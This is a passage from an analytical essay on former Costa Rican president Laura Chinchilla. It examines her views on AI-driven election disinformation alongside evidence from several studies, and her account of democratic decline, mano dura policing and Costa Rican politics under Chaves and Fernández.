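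Counts across countries suggest that such cases are now common. Ríos Tobar (2026), in *De Colombia a Brasil*, cites a German Marshall Fund report that found significant deepfake campaigns in 39 percent of the elections it had monitored in 30 countries since late 2023. That figure does not measure how many voters saw the fakes or believed them. She also writes that AI has helped to spread stories of electoral fraud in Latin America's 2026 elections, but gives no figures. Those stories could do damage even if they change no votes, because they are aimed at the losers' willingness to accept the count. Chinchilla gave the same reason for worrying about false news during the first round of Brazil's 2018 election.

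Corrections may not undo the damage. International IDEA's *Democracia e integridad informativa* (2025) describes manipulated realities as difficult to reverse even after someone has debunked them. (International IDEA is an intergovernmental body that studies elections, and has no connection with Grupo IDEA.)

In Chinchilla's own country, QCostarica's *Artificial intelligence could taint Costa Rica's 2026 elections* quoted strategists, legislators and academics who feared that many Costa Ricans could not recognise a deepfake and that the law had no penalty for making one. These warnings were predictions, so they are not evidence of what happened in the campaign.

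### Chatbots, paid operations and WhatsApp

Chatbots and the AI summaries above search results now do what she expected of home assistants, which did not become the main way people look things up. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to search pages with an AI summary, and in 15 percent of visits to pages without one. The difference is in the direction she predicted, though part of it may come from the kind of question that triggers a summary, since some questions need only one answer.

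She was concerned about power over what people know, and said less about whether the single answer would be right, which it often isn't. In a 2025 study led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, public broadcasters in 18 countries asked four AI assistants questions about the news and found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Before the Dutch election that October, the country's data protection authority asked four chatbots for voting advice on behalf of invented voters. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots' first choice was one of two parties, one on the far right and one on the left, even though the voters' profiles matched the programmes of many different parties. All this evidence is from Europe and North America. Errors could well be more frequent for a local election in a small Latin American country, because the models have less material about it to learn from,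 but that is a guess.

The interference industry already existed when she wrote. Atlantic Council researchers found people in Mexico's 2018 election who sold likes and shares on Facebook and Twitter, including the businessman Carlos Merlo. They found much less of this in Brazil and Colombia. By 2025 the trade had its own abbreviation in Spanish, DaaS ("disinformation as a service"), which International IDEA's *Inteligencia artificial e integridad de la información* (2025) lists among its terms.

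The sellers' own figures deserve suspicion. In 2022 reporters posing as clients recorded a sales pitch in which Tal Hanan, an Israeli contractor, said that his team had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27. OpenAI provided firmer evidence in June 2025, when it reported that a marketing company in the Philippines had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of comments praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The same month, Argentina's government accused what it called a Russian-financed network of recruiting local people to spread content favourable to Russia. Russia's embassy denied the accusation. These cases support Chinchilla's claim that interference is for sale, but none of them shows that a buyer won an election with it.

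Researchers have since run the kind of test that was missing in 2018. Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid Brazilians to stop opening images, videos and audio on WhatsApp for three weeks before the 2022 election. The participants saw much less false content than a comparison group that used WhatsApp as usual, but they were no better at telling false rumours from true ones and no less polarised. Three weeks is short, and the participants had already received years of messages. Still, the result suggests that reducing people's exposure during a campaign does less than Chinchilla's warnings imply.

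### Are the fears exaggerated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". False content was already plentiful and easy to produce, they wrote, and demand limits its influence. A small group of committed partisans consumes most of it, and that group does not grow in proportion to the supply. They also doubted that better fakes would matter much, because a real photograph with a false caption already works well.

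Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar view in 2024 after examining 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, such as when candidates used AI to translate or voice their own speeches. They judged that people could have made similar deceptive content cheaply without AI.

The argument about demand is strong when a fake confirms what people already believe. It is weaker for the Macri video, in which a fake Macri told his own supporters that their candidate had withdrawn, which they had no particular wish to believe. If it worked, it was because the message seemed to come from a man they trusted, and a convincing imitation of his face and voice was hard to produce without AI.

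Evidence from chatbot conversations also weakens the sceptics' case, which relied on findings that personalised messages persuade only slightly better than general ones. In experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025, people discussed an election with a chatbot instructed to argue for one candidate. It shifted opposition voters by around ten points on average in Canada and Poland, and by less in the United States. However, the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would first have to get voters to do the same.

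Ríos Tobar, who runs International IDEA's work in Latin America, writes that the catastrophic forecasts of two years earlier have not come true. She calls for a less alarmist but more active response. She adds that electoral authorities in the region are starting to use AI themselves, for instance to answer citizens' questions and check campaign spending.

Chinchilla has not replied to the sceptics directly, but her recent account of democratic decline is compatible with theirs. When she listed its causes for Lilienström in June 2026, she included disinformation along with polarisation, distrust of institutions, inequality and the rise of populist and authoritarian movements. Of the forecasts in her 2019 article, the loss of trust in authentic recordings has held up best, and the sceptics' studies of persuasion barely address it.

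### Who decides what is false?

A law against disinformation requires somebody to decide what counts as disinformation, and that person may have a stake in the decision. Del Campo (2024), in *Soluciones alternativas a la desinformación*, writes that controlling the spread of content is the quickest and easiest way to deal with material that people perceive as dangerous. Internet companies have therefore removed, blocked and labelled more and more of it, including posts by heads of state. Del Campo, who works on freedom of expression at the University of Palermo in Buenos Aires, would rather address the sources of disinformation than its distribution. The UN's special rapporteur on free expression told the Human Rights Council in 2021 that any response should rest on international human rights law, and asked companies to review their business models.

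In her 2025 blog post, Chinchilla answers the question she left open in 2019 by saying that elected bodies should set the limits. This addresses one version of the objection, that private companies should not decide what citizens may say, but it does less for someone who fears state censorship. The only harm she mentions from excessive regulation is to productivity and innovation, not to speech.

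Her rule is also hard to apply to Brazil, where judges have set most of the limits. After Congress failed to pass a bill on platforms' duties, the Supreme Court changed the rules itself in June 2025. Platforms can now be liable for many kinds of illegal content if they ignore a complaint, even without a court order. The judges were interpreting the constitution and an existing law, so Chinchilla could reasonably defend the decision as enforcement. But the judges are unelected, and critics have complained that the court kept many of its orders to block accounts secret.

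In the same post, she warns that populist leaders with real majorities undermine the rule of law, sometimes through "legal subterfuges", and that an electoral mandate is no reason to relax. The harder problem is that such a government is also an elected body, and it could pass a disinformation law and use it against journalists. The Commission she chaired had noted that Venezuela copied Germany's law on online content. She wants stronger support for judges, prosecutors, journalists and civil society, which points to a safeguard, but she has not written one into her proposal for technology companies. Such a safeguard would mean at least that an independent court can overturn an order to remove a post and that the public can read the order.

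## How does she explain democratic decline in Latin America, and what has she done at the Club de Madrid?

Chinchilla blames Latin America's democratic decline mainly on states that fail to protect or serve their citizens, and on the organised crime that has grown in those states. Frightened and disappointed voters then accept leaders who promise order and weaken the courts. She includes disinformation as a contributing cause in only some of her accounts. As president of the Club de Madrid, she has made democracy and international cooperation her priorities, and digital governance is a small part of her work on cooperation.

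### Crime, distrust and weak courts

In Infobae's *La mirada de la expresidenta de Costa Rica* (May 2026), Chinchilla said that Latin America had a "democratic spring" from the mid-1980s. She said that over the past ten or twelve years, presidents have concentrated power in their own hands, weakened the courts, persecuted independent media and left less room for rivals. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, in which those in power gradually reduce the checks on their power, often after winning a fair election.

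Chinchilla explained why voters tolerate democratic decline at a meeting of the Inter American Press Association, which summarised her talk in *Authoritarianism Advances When Democracy Fails to Respond* (2025). She said that nearly 75 percent of Latin Americans believe their governments serve elites and more than half feel unsafe. Only 13 percent trust political parties, 20 percent legislatures and 25 percent the judiciary. The trust figures appear to match the 2020 round of Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey, so they were about five years old and came from the first year of the pandemic. She also said that a growing number of people would accept an undemocratic government if it met their demands, which the survey supports. In 2023, 54 percent said they would not mind such a government if it solved their problems, up from 44 percent in 2002.

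She considers organised crime the main threat to the region's institutions. In *Organized Crime as a Strategic Threat to Democratic Governance in the Hemisphere*, an interview with Diálogo, a magazine published by the US military's Southern Command, she described what she calls criminal governance, saying that "criminals are sitting at the table governing our countries." In her account, criminal groups control territory and parts of the economy, launder their profits through legal businesses and bribe officials. Some politicians give them control of an area in exchange for political support.

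Her interviews together describe a vicious circle. Courts and prosecutors are weak, so most crimes go unpunished and citizens grow angry. Governments want quick results, so they order raids and mass arrests and put soldiers on the streets. Some also take away judges' independence in the name of fighting crime. This weakens the courts further, and criminal groups gain ground.

She overstated the evidence when she told Infobae that all global reports show democracy weakening faster in Latin America than in any other region. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, reported in 2024 that Latin America and the Caribbean was becoming more democratic, against the global trend. She was more careful a month later, when Lilienström asked about the Economist Intelligence Unit's latest index, in which global scores had stabilised after eight years of decline. She called the finding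 encouraging but thought it might be only a pause.

### Does mano dura work?

Mano dura ("iron fist") is harsh security policy that sets rights and legal limits aside. Chinchilla told Infobae that only structural measures work: professional judges and prosecutors, better police, and social policies that keep young people out of crime. She conceded to Diálogo that tough policies may bring short-term gains, but said they fail in the medium term.

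El Salvador is the hardest case for Chinchilla. President Nayib Bukele declared a state of emergency in March 2022 and has since jailed more than 80,000 people, many with little evidence against them. The official homicide rate, already falling before then, went from above 50 per 100,000 people in 2018 to about 2 in 2024. Critics dispute how the government counts homicides, but the fall is enormous and has lasted too long to dismiss as a brief effect. Laura Fernández, Costa Rica's president since May 2026, has taken Bukele as her model. She defended her own mano dura policy in October 2026, as eju.tv's *Costa Rica* (2026) reported.

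Events in El Salvador support Chinchilla's argument about the damage to democracy. Bukele's legislators replaced the constitutional judges in 2021, and the new judges let him seek a second consecutive term, which the constitution had seemed to forbid. In 2025 the legislature abolished limits on re-election.

Ecuador's experience also supports her argument about effectiveness. President Daniel Noboa sent the army against the gangs in January 2024. Homicides fell that year, then reached a record in 2025. Ecuador is probably a better comparison for Costa Rica than El Salvador is, because much of the violence in both Ecuador and Costa Rica comes from groups fighting over cocaine routes, whereas El Salvador's gangs lived mostly off local extortion.

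Chinchilla told Infobae that Costa Rica is on a similar path to Ecuador's. Homicide rates rose in both countries, but far more in Ecuador, where the rate went from about 7 per 100,000 in 2019 to about 45 in 2023. Costa Rica's reached about 17 in 2023, a national record, and then roughly levelled off.

She offers her own presidency as evidence for the alternative. She told Diálogo that, faced with a security crisis, she brought police, prosecutors and judges together through common training and joint task forces so that police evidence would stand up in court. The homicide rate fell from about 11 per 100,000 in 2010 to just under 9 in 2013, but it was back above 11 by 2015, so either the reforms did not last or something else had caused the fall.

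### How much weight does she give technology?

Chinchilla gave Lilienström five causes of democratic erosion, including disinformation, but did not rank them. She also described disinformation as one of several pressures in the United States, and went into more detail about the independence of judges, tensions with the press and attempts to reshape the electoral system.

Technology does not come up in the Infobae interview, which contains her fullest account of democratic backsliding, or in the one with Diálogo. Both took place at a security conference, so the interviewers asked about crime. The press association's summary is better evidence of her emphasis, because she was speaking to newspaper publishers, in conversation with Silvio Waisbord, the media scholar who had also commented on Brazil's 2018 election, and the causes she gave were still distrust, insecurity and inefficient states.

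Chinchilla also faults politicians for how they use social media. In Diario El Mundo's *Laura Chinchilla expresidenta de Costa Rica advierte que Latinoamérica ha perdido relevancia* (2026), she complained that the region's leaders now insult each other on these platforms instead of using diplomatic channels, and that other regions have lost interest in dealing with Latin America as a result.

She seems to treat technology as an amplifier, but she has never set out how much it adds or traced how false content feeds the fear and distrust at the centre of her explanation. That link would be easy to propose, since a voter who sees a stream of crime videos on a phone may feel less safe whether or not homicides are rising.

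### Costa Rica under Chaves and Fernández

Rodrigo Chaves, a former World Bank economist, was president of Costa Rica from 2022 to 2026 and attacked the courts, the legislature and the press throughout his term. By one count, he did so 14 times in 2023 and 91 times in 2024. Chinchilla became one of his most prominent critics. She is also a political opponent. She won the presidency in 2010 for the National Liberation Party (PLN), whose candidate came second in the 2026 election.

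Their argument began with crime, when Chaves blamed legislators and judges for the security crisis in November 2023. Chinchilla called him a "defeated and frustrated man" and said he was telling criminals that the government had given up its duty to pursue them, according to QCostaRica's *Rodrigo Chaves calls Laura Chinchilla hypocritical and mean* (2024). She also complained in The Tico Times' *Ex-President Criticizes Costa Rica’s Rising Homicides* (2023) that resources for the police, prosecutors and investigators had been shrinking.

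Chaves answered in January 2024 by attacking her motives, without addressing police budgets. He said she had come to him "smiling" when she wanted his government's support for her bid to lead the Inter-American Development Bank, and became "petty" once it was clear she could not win. She replied on X that insults dishonour the person who utters them.

Chaves had a stronger case about the comptroller general, Marta Acosta, who audits public spending and whom Chinchilla and 37 other women had defended. He said that Acosta's readings of the law were "inexplicable" in some cases and were holding up the country's progress. Chinchilla has made a similar complaint about democracies in general. In her talk to the press association, she said that "veto-cracy", in which too many people can block a decision, had paralysed the United States, and she called for a state that responds in time. She has not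 said which of Costa Rica's vetoes she would remove, so it is hard to say how her reform of a slow state would differ from his, beyond her respect for oversight officials.

Much of her criticism came in texts she signed with others. The Tico Times' *Former Costa Rican Presidents Unite Against Democracy Criticism* (2024) reported a letter from eight former presidents after Chaves called the country a "perfect dictatorship". According to Centroamérica360, he conceded that "dictatorship" was perhaps not the right word and offered "perfect tyranny" instead. She also signed a statement by Grupo IDEA, an association of former Spanish and Latin American leaders. The Tico Times reported that the statement accused Chaves of calling the press "scoundrels" and using government advertising and the tax authority against critical media.

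The same eight former presidents defended the electoral tribunal in November 2025 (The Tico Times, *Former Costa Rican Presidents Defend Democratic Institutions*, 2025). US congressman Mario Díaz-Balart had objected to proceedings to lift Chaves's immunity over accusations that Chaves was campaigning from office, which Costa Rican law forbids. The legislature later voted not to lift it. The eight came from rival parties, which gives their statements some weight. But Chaves had built his career on running against that political class, so a joint letter may not have hurt him.

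Most of the disinformation in these disputes was of a kind that Chinchilla's work on elections had barely covered. Hernández-Arroyo's University of Costa Rica essay, *Posverdad y narrativas engañosas*, examines false claims and misleading narratives from Chaves and his team between 2022 and 2024. They spoke openly and needed no encrypted network. Labelling bots or tracing who paid for an advertisement would not help much against a president at a weekly press conference. Journalists able to contradict him would help more, but the Committee to Protect Journalists warned in *Costa Rica’s press freedom hangs in the balance ahead of presidential election* that Fernández was likely to continue Chaves's crackdown on them.

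Two weeks before the election of 1 February 2026, Chinchilla told the news agency Europa Press that the vote was "more a matter of authoritarianism" than of left and right, and that authoritarianism was now Costa Ricans' preferred option. El Sol de la Florida carried the interview in *Chinchilla advierte riesgo para una transición sin oposición* (2026). She said worries about migration and security help parties that promise mano dura, and that voters sometimes swing to the right just to punish whoever governs. She thought Fernández, Chaves's former minister, was well ahead but might face a second round.

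Fernández won in the first round with about 48 percent of the vote. Capacity4dev's *Costa Rica Resumen del entorno propicio* notes that she had promised to continue many of Chaves's policies, above all on security. Voters kept the governing side in power, so a desire to punish it can't explain the result. It is less clear whether they chose authoritarianism, because the result doesn't distinguish voters who only wanted a hard line on crime from those who also wanted weaker courts.

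Chinchilla and Fernández clashed over Nicaragua in June. Fernández said that Nicaraguans had their internal problems and a form of government "that they have chosen to have", and that she wanted a peaceful relationship with her neighbour. Chinchilla apologised to Nicaraguans for these "atrocious" words, according to Ramírez (2026) in *Ignorancia o indiferencia*. She said that international observers had questioned Daniel Ortega's last three re-elections, and that the regime had jailed or disqualified seven presidential candidates before the 2021 election. Chinchilla is right on the facts, and Fernández avoided a question about repression. But Fernández's government has a reason for tact that a former president does not, because Costa Rica shares a long border with Nicaragua.

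As president, Chinchilla had her own conflict with Ortega when Nicaragua occupied a piece of Costa Rican territory. She told Lilienström that some people urged her to reconsider the country's decision to have no army, but she went to the International Court of Justice instead. The court ruled in 2015 that the land was Costa Rica's, and the case is her favourite example of law achieving more than force. The court also found, however, that her government had built a border road without the required environmental study.

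### The Grupo IDEA forum in Miami

On 10 November 2026, nine former leaders met at Miami Dade College to discuss how to protect well-being without sacrificing freedom in the age of AI. Grupo IDEA organised the event. La Prensa's *Expresidentes iberoamericanos premiarán a María Corina Machado en un foro en Miami* (2026) describes the group's former presidents as right and centre-right. According to Miami Dade College, Chinchilla had also taken part the year before.

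The programme put AI on a different panel from hers. Her panel was about freedom and the rule of law versus stability, a theme that *Nine Former Ibero-American Leaders Convene in Miami to Discuss Ending Dictatorships* (Colon, 2026) summarises as the tension between security and democratic institutions. Four other former presidents, including Colombia's Álvaro Uribe, were on the panel about algorithms, corporate power and control of digital space. Its topics included the risk that technology regulation becomes a tool of censorship.

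Colon reports, without quoting her, that on the panel she warned against growing acceptance of authoritarian governments when security concerns override institutions and rights. She had made the same point in an interview of 5 November, which Diario Las Américas headlined with her view that "acceptance" of mano dura governments calls democracies into question. The newspaper is not independent of Grupo IDEA, because its editor, Nelson Mezerhane, also directs the foundation linked to the group.

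Her warning fit a little awkwardly with the rest of the forum, which concentrated on Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua, because the leaders who now make mano dura popular, Bukele above all, are mostly on the right. She shares the forum's concern about those three countries. Cabrera reported that around the forum she called for continued international pressure on Cuba and acknowledged the commitment of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state.

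The group's secretary-general, Asdrúbal Aguiar, disagrees with her about the public. In *IDEA y la dignidad humana como frontera de la democracia*, Aguiar (2026) denies that people are disenchanted with democracy or ready to give up their freedoms. He blames great-power rivalry, politicians who divide societies, and a "feast of algorithms" that spreads lies. The Latinobarómetro figures support Chinchilla's view of the public, although people who tell a pollster that they would accept an undemocratic government may be complaining about their current one.

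### What the Club de Madrid does

The Club de Madrid was working on AI well before Chinchilla became its president. Its annual dialogue in October 2019, when she was vice-president, was about how AI could support democratic governance. She was also chairing the Kofi Annan Commission at the time, but dozens of former leaders took part in the dialogue, so its conclusions can't be attributed to her. The Club has since worked with RegulatingAI, a podcast on AI policy.

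Some members of the Club de Madrid have gone further than Chinchilla. Petre Roman, a former prime minister of Romania, has called for a global treaty on AI, while her model, the Global Digital Compact, is not binding. The closest existing agreement to Roman's treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It will bind the states that ratify it, but most countries have not signed it.

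Disinformation and technology were topics at her first press breakfast as president, but neither became a separate priority. *Laura Chinchilla alerta sobre la fragmentación de América Latina* (2026) lists her aims for 2026 to 2028 as revitalising democracy, strengthening international cooperation, and promoting equity, inclusion and sustainability. By June she had narrowed them to the first two.

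The Club's 2026 annual dialogue was about how to govern and pay for global public goods, which benefit every country but which none can supply alone. Chinchilla counts digital governance among them. She also mentioned Global Public Investment, a proposal for all countries to pay into common funds according to their means, share in the benefits and have a say in the spending. Aid today mostly comes from rich donors, who decide where it goes. If applied to AI, the proposal might give a country such as Costa Rica a vote on how to spend money for testing models or training regulators, but Chinchilla has not worked out such a scheme.

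Chinchilla admits that former leaders have no power to make decisions. In Teleprensa's *Chinchilla defiende la "diplomacia en la sombra" del Club de Madrid* (2026), she described their method as "a kind of diplomacy in the shadows". Members stay in contact with people in government, advise international initiatives and work with activists. The Club has more than 130 members from over 70 countries, so one of them can usually reach a minister by phone. A serving leader may also take unwelcome advice more easily from someone who has held the same job and no longer competes for it.

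She gave no example of a decision that this had changed. That is partly because a president who changes course after a private call has little reason to say so, so outsiders have to take the Club's influence largely on trust. Its public appeals are easier to follow. In January, after US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, Chinchilla warned that Venezuela could lose its chance of an orderly transition unless the opposition had a part in it. In late October the opposition leader, María Corina Machado, was still in Panama, preparing to go home.
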